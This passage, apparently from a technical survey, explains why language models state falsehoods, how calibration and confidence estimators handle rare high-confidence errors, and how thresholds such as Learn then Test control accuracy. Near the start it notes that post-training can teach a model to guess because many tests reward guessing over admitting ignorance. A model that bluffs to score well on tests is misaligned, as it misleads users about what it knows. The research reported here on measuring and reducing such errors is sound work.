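The third model in the table does the same for birthdays. Its δ is 0.20 because a fifth of its output is a reply that the training text doesn't contain. This miscalibration over texts is harmless to a user, who would rather read "I don't know" than a random date. Post-training can teach a model to reply this way, since the model no longer has to match the training text. It can also teach a model to guess, because many tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

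The theorem about single mentions also covers only some kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala expect most books and articles to appear in the training text many times, so their result doesn't explain why models invent references. In 2023, for example, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained cases a model had made up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles. If so, letting the model consult a database would help, even one built only from its training text.

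The more general bound can apply to these cases because it doesn't depend on why a model fails to distinguish valid texts from errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this with *trigram models*, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with "she" or "he", because that word is too far back to affect it. If sentences ending in "her mind" and "his mind" are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however many of them were in its training data.

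Kalai and Vempala also assume that every training text is true and contains at most one fact, that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They can relax the last assumption somewhat, but this weakens the bound. False statements in the training text would probably add errors. Departures from other assumptions could reduce errors, and they acknowledge that their lower bound may not hold when texts contain several facts.

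### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

If miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate, perhaps developers could reduce false statements by miscalibrating a model. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough that they could control how often each fact appeared in the training data.

The first experiments used *bigram models*, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the error rate could stay below the singleton rate without violating the bound.

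They then trained four older models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. They repeated a small share of the training examples several times to make the models miscalibrated. For the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, and false statements fell by about 40%.

Miao and Kearns state that this did not reduce accuracy, and accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" did stay about the same after the repetition began. But ordinary training would have kept improving it, so the model made fewer false statements but was less accurate than it would otherwise have been.

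The timing also mattered, in opposite ways for the two kinds of model:

| Examples repeated | T5 (two sizes) | GPT-2 (two sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Little or no change | 8% to 10% fewer false statements |
| Late in training | Fewer false statements | More false statements |
| Both | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Most current language models share GPT-2's basic design, so the 40% reduction may well not carry over to them. The bound can't explain the difference, because it only sets a minimum. A miscalibrated model can make fewer errors than the singleton rate, but a model that gives too much probability to false statements is also miscalibrated.

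Miao and Kearns think the method works by moving probability from uncertain statements to well-learned ones. But the model also gets more practice on the repeated facts, and the experiments don't fully separate this from the effect of miscalibration. They warn that a model trained this way might bring up the repeated facts too often. The experiments are not an entirely independent check on the theory, since the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which matches Kalai and Vempala.

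### New statements and false statements

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether calibration makes false statements unavoidable. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, every false statement the model generates is new, so its error rate can't exceed its innovation rate.

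They also prove a near-converse. Let u be the innovation rate, K the largest possible number of true statements, and M the number of statements absent from the training data. If all of these absent statements are equally likely to be true, then with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

err ≥ u × (1 − K/(εM)).

If M is 10,000 times K, then with 95% probability, at least 99.8% of the model's new statements are false. This bound applies to any model that produces new statements, whether or not it is calibrated. A calibrated model errs because it must produce new statements whenever there are true ones it has not seen. In the small world, the model that generates only the 800 texts it has seen avoids errors because it never produces anything new.

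Under the same assumption, Kalai and Vempala's original bound includes an error term that grows with the number of training examples. With the numbers above, the bound becomes uninformative after about 500 examples, which might suggest that more data could eliminate the errors. Kalai and Vempala remove this term by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in real text, an assumption Das and Srivastava don't need.

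The bound is much weaker when expressed through unseen facts instead of the innovation rate, because it divides the probability of an unseen fact by K + 1. If that probability is 20% and there are a million true statements, the bound guarantees only that a calibrated model will produce at least about one false statement in five million. This shows that errors must occur, but not that they must be common.

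The link between new and false statements is also nearly an assumption of the framework, which defines a statement as false if it never appears in the source of the training data. Even "I don't know" would count as false if that source never contained it. A model often produces new text without error, such as when it paraphrases a sentence or solves a new sum, so the result is useful only for arbitrary facts.

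Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that human and model judges rejected. But the judges decided whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the test provides little evidence about invented facts.

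## Rare errors made with high confidence

A low confidence score can indicate that a model guessed an answer, such as a person's birthday. Errors with scores near 1 are worse because people and software act on those answers without checking them. Good calibration limits how often such errors occur but doesn't eliminate them.

### What perfect calibration allows

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a million answers a score of 0.999. About 1,000 of them are wrong, and they have the same score as the 999,000 right ones. Someone who asks a single question will almost certainly get a right answer. A company whose software relies on these answers has an even chance of getting at least one wrong answer in about 700, since 0.999⁶⁹³ is about 0.5.

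High-confidence errors can be most of a good model's errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 990,000 answers a score of 0.999 and 10,000 a score of 0.95. It makes 990 errors in the first group and 500 in the second, so about two-thirds of its errors have the higher score. As a model improves, a very high score is justified for more of its answers, and a larger share of its remaining errors can fall among them.

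### Why the usual measures hardly change

Now suppose a model gives 1% of its answers a score of 0.999, but only 95% of those are correct. In a million answers, this group would contain 500 errors instead of the 10 expected from the score.

The ECE rises by 0.01 × (0.999 − 0.95) = 0.0005. Chance produces a gap of about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000 answers, so a test of ordinary size would not reveal the change. If the same bin also holds answers with scores that are slightly too low, the ECE may not rise at all. The Brier score's reliability error rises by only 0.01 × 0.049² = 0.000024. AUROC is no better at detecting these errors, since an estimator that ranked 1% of the wrong answers above every right one and sorted the rest perfectly would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

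Log loss rises more, because its penalty has no upper limit. In the example, it is 0.0015 higher than it would be with scores of 0.95. With scores of 0.999999 instead of 0.999, the difference would be 0.0049, while the rise in ECE would still round to 0.0005.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a measure that suits small probabilities better. If an event has a true probability p and the estimate is q, the penalty is

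p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the estimated error rate to the true one. Estimating an error rate of 0.1% when the truth is 5% gives a penalty of 45.1, while estimating 5% when the truth is 0.1% gives 2.9. The squared error is 0.0024 in both cases. Computing the penalty requires knowing the true error rate, which takes a lot of graded answers.

### How many answers a test needs

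Suppose a tester grades n high-confidence answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e and the answers are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e).

With this many answers, a model whose error rate is e or higher would make at least one error in at least 95% of such tests. A test with no errors therefore supports an error rate below e with 95% statistical confidence.

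| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

The number of graded answers needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, if none are wrong. For a rate of 0.1%, that is 2,995 answers, and a single error raises it to about 4,740. All the graded answers must also have the high confidence score being tested. If the model gives that score to 1% of its answers, the tester has to generate about 300,000 answers to get 2,995 with that score.

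The formula assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. It also assumes that the answers are independent, so 59 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 59 different questions.

Grading mistakes are a further obstacle. Even if all 2,995 of a model's answers were right, a grader that wrongly rejects 1% of right answers would reject about 30 of them. Somebody has to check each apparent error by hand, and some will turn out to be faults in the reference answers.

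### Slips, misconceptions and unfamiliar questions

Some high-confidence errors are easy to expose with a second look, while others survive almost any check that relies on the same model.

A model may nearly always give Canberra as the capital of Australia but write "Sydney" one time in twenty because the software picks tokens at random. This error is a *slip*. The model may still state 99% confidence in it, but ten further samples will almost never all repeat "Sydney". If the model instead writes "Sydney" 99% of the time, the error is a *misconception*. Ten further samples will all repeat it about 90% of the time, and sampling agreement will then be perfect.

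*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen samples per question and separated the errors repeated in every sample from the inconsistent ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting the inconsistent errors and 0.46 for the repeated ones.

An AUROC below chance follows from the definition if the entropy comes from the same samples. Repeated errors have an entropy of 0, and no right answer can have a lower entropy, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. According to Althoubi, Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors stay about as common or become more common as models grow. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) points out that earlier work had not measured what share of all errors falls among the answers with high agreement.

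In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people independently ran the same tests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person on 28% of the questions, and for at least one person on 50%. Many of these errors were therefore not accidents of sampling. But some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. Althoubi reports that shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%. A few of the questions may also have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

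Reasoning before answering makes errors repeat more. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without written reasoning. Each model answered every question eight times, on five question sets. He then measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If six of the eight answers are wrong, four of them identical and two unlike any other, C is 12/30 = 0.4.

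C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.13. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. C rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, but their direction is consistent.

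Reasoning also cut the share of questions that the models mostly got wrong by a factor of about 2.7, on average. A reasoning model makes fewer errors, but repeated sampling reveals a smaller share of those that remain.

A model can also give a wrong answer consistently under one wording of a question but not under another. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first selected factual questions that a model consistently answered correctly. Then they put a chatty introduction before each question, such as one from a child needing help with a school project, and collected the answers that were now wrong. Depending on the model and the certainty measure, 10% to 40% of these errors had certainty scores above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

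That range overstates how certain the models were, because the cut-off for Mistral-7B was a probability of only 0.5 for the answer's first token. The result for the instruction-tuned version is more worrying, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

The high-certainty errors also recurred more often than chance would predict when Simhi and colleagues used a second introduction, about two students taking a test. On TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that led the instruction-trained Mistral model to such an error under either introduction did so under both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. For the other 64%, changing the introduction changed the answer or the certainty, so rewording a question may expose errors that repeating it does not. The study leaves out misconceptions because it includes only questions that the model could answer.

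Unfamiliar questions are harder to define, but questions with a false premise, such as those about something that doesn't exist, are a clear case because no text can contain the right answer. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) put 110 such questions to the 3-billion-parameter (approximate size) model that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. For 69% of them, the model made up an answer and stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Three other small models did this for 7% to 26% of the questions, so a rate as high as 69% is not inevitable at that size.

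On 76 of the false-premise questions, withholding an answer whenever five samples disagreed reduced the number of confidently invented answers from 57 to 2. The invented answers mostly varied from sample to sample, as guesses about unseen birthdays do. An unfamiliar question therefore does not always lead to a repeated error, and disagreement between samples gave a warning that the model's stated confidence did not.

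### How much of this is miscalibration

If a group of answers has a score of s and an accuracy of a, its error rate is

1 − a = (1 − s) + (s − a).

The first part would remain even with perfect calibration. The second part is miscalibration, which can be corrected using graded answers. The table applies this split to the invented example and to two groups of real answers.

| Answers | Errors the scores imply | Actual errors | Excess |
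|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, score 0.999 | 0.1% | 5% | 4.9 points |
| Apple's on-device model, factual questions | about 1% | about 71% | about 70 points |
| GPT-6 Luna as a judge, score of 0.9 or more | at most 10% | 23% | at least 13 points |

The second row comes from another part of the audit by Pandey and colleagues. The on-device model answered 2,900 factual questions with an average stated confidence of 98.8%. It was wrong with at least 80% confidence on 67.9% of them, and its ECE was 0.70. Miscalibration accounts for nearly all of these confident errors. They are not rare, and grading a few dozen answers would have revealed the problem.

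Because the scores have an AUROC of only 0.47, recalibration would make them much like estimator A's, at about 0.29 for nearly every answer. No high-confidence answers would remain, right or wrong. The three other small models were hardly better, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. Pandey and colleagues also tested whether a user could spot the on-device model's confident errors from 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and readability. A classifier that used all 15 reached an AUROC of only 0.55.

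The third row comes from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether each of 9,852 items contained a particular kind of error, such as a false claim or a broken instruction. For four typed decision models, including Jev, 10% to 30% of wrong answers had a confidence of 0.9 or more. The figure was 47% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers also used as a decision model, and 69% for GPT-6 Sol.

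GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its errors at this level of confidence, but it was this confident in 88% of all its verdicts. If its confidence carried no information, about 88% of its errors would have been at this level too. The decision model clef was this confident in 25% of its verdicts, and these contained 10% of its errors, which is better but far from perfect. GPT-6 Sol wrote its probabilities as text, whereas the other models returned them directly, so the two kinds of confidence are not fully comparable.

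GPT-6 Luna was correct on 77% of the verdicts it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more. A calibrated model would have been correct on at least 90%, so more than half of the errors at this confidence level are due to miscalibration. The miscalibration was much worse when GPT-6 Luna judged whether a response agreed with a source text. On these items, its accuracy stayed below 50% at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

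Even a perfectly calibrated estimator gives high confidence to a wrong answer if it can't distinguish that answer from a large group of mostly right ones. Suppose 97% of the answers that a model repeats in every sample are right. A calibrated agreement score gives all of them 0.97, including the 3% that are misconceptions. Calibration could lower the score of the misconceptions only by also lowering the score of the right answers. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, calibration would lower both considerably. According to Althoubi, the model was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed, so much of that confidence was miscalibration.

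*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports the share of errors that had high scores, but not whether there were more of these errors than the scores implied. Its figures therefore don't show how many of its errors belong to each part.

### Whether a better estimator would remove them

High-confidence errors are partly due to poor estimators, and a better estimator would give many of them lower scores. Suppose new information picks out 10,000 of the million answers scored 0.999 in the earlier example, and these contain 900 of the 1,000 errors. A calibrated estimator that uses this information would give those answers a score of 0.91 and the other 990,000 about 0.9999. The number of errors at the highest score would fall from 1,000 to 100. The old score averaged over the difference in accuracy between the two groups, which is the kind of difference that grouping loss measures.

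For the on-device model, agreement among five samples predicts whether an answer is right much better than stated confidence does, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.53 on TriviaQA. Pandey and colleagues then used agreement to decide which answers to withhold for 103 factual questions. The model had confidently answered 59 of these questions incorrectly. The system returned only 29 answers, 5 of them wrong. Confident errors fell from 57% of the questions to 5%, but 17% of the returned answers were still wrong, and the system had withheld 20 of the 44 right answers.

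An estimator needs something other than agreement to catch the errors that remain. One candidate is the model's activations, which may contain information about the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained probes on errors that models made with high certainty despite being able to answer correctly. These specialized probes beat general methods on such errors by only 1% to 5%, though this result comes from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

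Combining several signals from the same model may add little. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting repeated answers by confidence, on eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations clearly beat a simple majority vote. Weighting changed the chosen answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the change was right in 56% of those. Choosing among a model's answers differs from spotting its errors, but both are difficult when every sample contains the same mistake.

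Checking a model's answers against an outside source, such as a calculator or a reference book, can expose mistakes that the model repeats every time. But a second language model may share those mistakes. Research cited in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* found the same confident errors in models from different providers.

So the objection holds only where the estimator's information always distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, an estimator cannot remove every high-confidence error while still giving right answers high scores. A program can often distinguish them in arithmetic by working out the answer itself, but no program can do so for a birthday that was never recorded.

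A better estimator also gives higher confidence scores, which take more graded answers to check. Confirming an error rate of about one in 10,000 among the 990,000 answers would require grading tens of thousands of them.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear. This matters because companies test models on hundreds or thousands of questions and then run them on millions or billions. Wu and Hilton point out that if an event is much rarer than one in n, a test of n samples nearly always gives an estimate of 0, so the tester can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

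In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that an answer to each test question would show an unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether one answer does. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones tend to grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. If p is the largest probability expected among n questions, −ln p falls by a roughly constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten.

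Suppose the largest probability of a behaviour on any one question is one in a million among 100 questions and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 6.1 for 10,000 questions and 4.1 for 100,000, or probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A tester would almost never have seen the behaviour in 1,000 answers, but it would have a fair chance of appearing if people repeated the worst of the 100,000 questions a few dozen times.

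Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten largest probabilities in a test. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but a forecast that is off by a factor of ten could put an error rate of 0.01% at 0.1%. The forecasts are also sensitive to which questions are in the test, because they are based on only ten of them.

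Wu and Hilton estimate much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using two kinds of method. The first is *importance sampling*, which uses inputs chosen to make the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that choice. Suppose a rare word appears in one input in 500,000, and a model produces a certain output for half of the inputs that contain the word and for no others. The output's probability is then one in a million. If researchers can find the word, which is the difficult part, they can put it in every test input, see that the model produces the output half the time, and multiply by 1/500,000. This lets them estimate the probability accurately from a few dozen inputs.

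The second kind uses the model's activations instead of searching for inputs. In one version, researchers split the activations for each input into two parts, combine every first part with every second part, and count how many combinations would produce the output. With 65,536 inputs, there are more than 4 billion combinations. The method works only to the extent that the two parts vary independently.

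Both kinds of method did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the tests used very small models with one to four layers, inputs with independently drawn tokens, and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since the behaviours people worry about usually involve long texts or a series of actions.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined the weaknesses of these methods on similarly small models. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of 0. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate, because the two parts are not really independent. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If six steps each have a probability of 1/10 given the steps before, the event has a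 probability of one in a million. This method was often the most accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, the method that recombines activations could do better. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer that method for this reason.

Applying these methods to wrong answers would require an automatic way to recognize them. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model as the judge, for example by asking it whether a piece of code has a bug. The methods would then estimate how often the judge rejects an answer. If the judge wrongly rejects one right answer in 1,000, an estimated error rate below that level can't be trusted, however good the sampling method is.

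The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and Wu and Hilton's methods need an exact description of the inputs. Users ask about new topics, and some deliberately look for questions that make a model fail. Even an accurate estimate gives only a rate, which can help an operator decide whether to use the model but not which answers to check.

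## Deciding which answers to act on

An estimated error rate can help a company decide whether to use a model, but its software still has to decide what to do with each answer. An estimator, a recalibration function and a threshold together provide a procedure:

1. Give the answer a raw score with a per-answer confidence estimator.
2. Recalibrate the score.
3. Act on the answer if the calibrated score is above the threshold.
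4. Otherwise, withhold the answer or pass it to a person.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a correct action gains g, a wrong one loses l, and not acting gains nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, acting on it gains, on average,

pg − (1 − p)l.

This is positive when p is above l / (g + l). With g = 1 and l = 9, the threshold is 0.9.

The table applies this rule to estimators A, B and C, which score the same 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct. A scores every answer 0.80. B scores 700 answers 0.95 (665 of them correct) and the other 300 answers 0.45. C scores the same two groups 0.99 and 0.92. Acting on a correct answer always gains 1.

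| Loss from a wrong action | Threshold | Total with A | Total with B | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 200 | 560 | 200 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 350 | −1,000 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 | −35 |

With a loss of 9, A acts on nothing because 0.80 is below the threshold. C acts on everything and gets 800 − 200 × 9 = −1,000. B acts on its 700 better answers and gets 665 − 35 × 9 = 350. A's calibration prevents a loss, but A gains nothing because its scores don't separate the better answers from the rest. C's scores do separate them, but they are so inflated that every answer is above the threshold. Recalibrating C would give it the same scores as B and raise its total by 1,350.

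Passing an answer to a person also has a cost. If a review costs r and a wrong action costs e, acting is cheaper on average when (1 − p)e is less than r, so the threshold for p is 1 − r/e. If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is again 0.9.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an October 2026 preprint by Pedro Carvalho Brom, tested this rule on the typed decision models Jev and Laya. The models had to pick the purpose of a voice-assistant command from five options. At a threshold of 0.9, Jev's loss was equivalent to 0.25 human reviews per Portuguese command, compared with 1 if a person checked everything. The multilingual version of Laya was overconfident, and its loss was 0.99, almost the same as checking everything. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.79. When a wrong action counted as 100 reviews, Laya's loss was 3.04 before temperature scaling and 1.28 after it, so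 checking every command by hand would have been better in both cases.

### Setting a target for accuracy

Costs are often hard to put into numbers, so a company may instead require, say, 95% of the answers it acts on to be correct. Researchers study this as *selective prediction*. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) defines *coverage* as the share of questions that the system answers and *selective risk* as its average loss on those questions, which here is the error rate. B has an error rate of 20% at full coverage and 5% at 70% coverage. A's error rate stays at about 20% at any coverage, because the system can only withhold A's answers at random.

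Meeting an accuracy target requires scores that rank answers well, but the scores don't have to be calibrated, because someone can grade the answers above each threshold and see how many are right. In the comparison by Alves and Vermeersch, the probe's raw scores were too low, so a threshold of just 0.53 was enough to select answers that were 95% accurate.

However, a target of 80% accuracy applies to the average over all the answers acted on, while a threshold of 0.80 applies to each answer. Suppose a right action gains 1 and a wrong action loses 4, which sets the threshold at 0.80. With B's scores, the system acts on 700 answers and gains 665 − 35 × 4 = 525. A target of 80% accuracy would let it act on all 1,000 answers, for a gain of 800 − 200 × 4 = 0. The additional 300 answers are right only 45% of the time, but the first 700 are accurate enough to keep the average at 80%.

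The table shows how many of Gemma's answers each estimator could accept at different accuracy targets. The last column is for six question sets that the researchers did not use in training.

| Estimator | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% | At 95%, new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Text classifiers (three versions) | 73–75% | 9–23% | 3–5% | 0.3–0.4% |
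| Token probabilities, answer only | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Typed decision model (Laya) | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemma judging its own answer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The probe's AUROC was only 0.08 higher than that of the token probabilities, but at 95% accuracy it covered four times as many answers. This is possible because coverage at a high accuracy target depends only on the top of the ranking, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking. The probe also helped reviewers focus on answers that needed correcting. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers left for them were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

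Results from one kind of question may not hold for another. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its own answers. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, using these checks instead of average token probabilities raised coverage at a 10% error rate from 1% to 46%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same change lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44% to 40%, and a different score based on token probabilities did better.

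Some developers train a model to say "I don't know" instead of applying a threshold to its confidence scores. Such a model has a single error rate and a single coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the threshold of the score-based method until both methods have the same coverage, and then compares their error rates. Otherwise, a method could look better just because it answers fewer questions.

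### Why observed accuracy is a poor guide

A system may be required to get at least 95% of its accepted answers right. The lowest confidence threshold that meets this target on a graded sample often misses it on new answers, because luck affects which thresholds pass on the sample.

Suppose the target is 95% accuracy, and the true accuracy above a certain threshold is 94%. In a sample of 500 graded answers above that threshold, the measured accuracy will be 95% or more about one time in five. There are usually many thresholds to choose from, and picking the lowest one that passes favours those whose samples overstate their accuracy. The true accuracy at the chosen threshold tends to be close to the target, and it falls below the target about half the time.

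Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by choosing thresholds on nine-tenths of their answers and testing them on the rest. The probe still met its targets. One of the text classifiers, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was almost twice the intended 3%.

Brom measured the problem more systematically, in 190 evaluations covering different models, languages and subjects. In the main design, he treated 2,000 graded items as the whole population, drew thousands of samples from it, chose a threshold on each sample, and computed the true accuracy above that threshold in the population. He counted an evaluation as a failure if the threshold missed its target in clearly more than 5% of the samples.

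Choosing by observed accuracy failed in 147 of the 190 evaluations. Averaged over evaluations, it missed the target in 29% to 48% of the samples, depending on the kind of model.

### Learn then Test

A safer method accepts a threshold only if the graded answers give strong evidence that it meets the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a general way to do this for any trained model. For an accuracy target, it works as follows:

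1. Choose the target, such as 95%, and the acceptable chance of choosing a bad threshold, such as 5%. List the possible thresholds before looking at the graded answers.
2. Start with the highest threshold that has enough answers above it for a test to succeed. Count the answers above it and how many are correct.
3. Compute the probability of getting at least that many correct answers if the true accuracy were exactly 95%.
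4. If this probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes. Move to the next lower one and repeat.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the lowest one that passed.

Here is an invented example with five thresholds:

| Threshold | Answers above it | Correct | Observed accuracy | Probability in step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 99% | 0.04 | Passes |
| 0.98 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 0.03 | Passes |
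| 0.95 | 400 | 388 | 97% | 0.04 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 600 | 576 | 96% | 0.15 | Fails |
| 0.85 | 700 | 665 | 95% | 0.54 | Not tested |

Learn then Test chooses a threshold of 0.95 and accepts 400 answers. Going by observed accuracy alone, someone would choose 0.85 and accept 700. At 0.90, the observed accuracy is above the target, but a threshold with a true accuracy of 95% would have an observed accuracy at least this high 15% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to justify choosing 0.90.

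Testing many thresholds usually raises the chance that a bad one, with true accuracy below 95%, passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the highest bad one passes. It tests that threshold only once, so this happens at most 5% of the time, however long the list is. If the order isn't fixed in advance, a simple alternative is to divide the 5% among all the thresholds, but this makes each test harder to pass.

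*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold and accepts as many answers as that limit allows.

Learn then Test met Brom's criterion in all 190 evaluations, but it accepted fewer answers than choosing by observed accuracy. Out of every 1,000 answers, it accepted 478 instead of 659 for Jev, and 89 instead of 277 for the released versions of Laya. The samples came from the same items that Brom used to check the result, which is the situation the theorem covers, so the perfect record mainly shows that small departures from the theorem's conditions, such as using the observed scores as the list of thresholds, did no harm.

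Brom also tested a rule that uses a Bayesian lower limit on accuracy. Across 128 evaluations, it accepted more answers on average than Learn then Test, and although it has no guarantee, it clearly failed in only one. For a version of Laya that Brom had trained further on Portuguese commands, the rule needed about 14 more reviews than choosing a threshold by observed accuracy for each wrong action it prevented. For Jev, it needed 78 to 92 more, partly because Jev rounds its scores to two decimals, which often left no threshold that could pass. A stricter rule is therefore worth using only if a wrong action is worse than having to do that many extra reviews.

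### What the guarantee covers

Learn then Test guarantees that, for at least 95% of possible samples of graded answers, the chosen threshold gives an accuracy of at least 95% on the answers that the system later accepts. Even when the threshold achieves this accuracy, up to one in 20 accepted answers can be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't identify which ones.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its scores are uncalibrated, as long as future questions come from the same source as the graded ones. If the scores are poor, few thresholds pass, and the system withholds most or all of its answers.

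The same limits apply to *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that usually return a set of possible answers instead of one. A typical version finds a cut-off score that about 90% of the correct options exceeded on graded questions, then returns every option above it on new questions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that these methods control the average risk over test cases.

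Brom's results on political claims illustrate such a guarantee. The task was to predict a fact-checker's rating on a six-level scale from the claim alone. No rule produced a threshold for 90% accuracy, and Jev was right on only 45% of its 20 most confident ratings. Conformal sets contained the right rating about 90% of the time, but did so by including an average of 3.9 to 4.6 of the six ratings.

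An overall guarantee, like good overall calibration, can also hide poor performance on some groups of questions. Suppose 80% of a system's accepted answers are about history, and 98% of those are right. The other 20% are about medicine, and 83% of those are right. Overall accuracy is then 95%. If the share of medical answers rises to 40%, overall accuracy falls to 92%, even though the model is no worse on either subject.

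Salem and colleagues produced this kind of failure with three small open models on multiple-choice questions. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set a threshold for each group of questions, using a stricter test for each so that all the guarantees would hold at once. On ARC-Challenge, two of the models had no violations in 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, the method either withheld every answer or still exceeded the limit in some groups.

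### When the inputs change

A small change in the questions can make thresholds miss their target too often. Brom tested thresholds on about 3,000 further commands in each of two languages, taken from the same public dataset as the original 2,000. In two of the six cases, both Learn then Test and the Bayesian rule missed the target in more than the permitted 5% of samples. The worse case was the further trained version of Laya, whose accuracy was 97.5% on the original commands and 96.5% on the new ones. Learn then Test missed a 99% target for it in 30% of the samples. In the other case, Learn then Test exceeded the limit only slightly, missing the target in 6.1% of the samples.

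Changing the language did much more damage. Brom chose a threshold to meet a 95% target for Jev on English commands, then applied it to the same commands in 51 other locales (languages or regional variants). The threshold met the target in only 8 of them. Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, so checking calibration error would not have revealed the failures.

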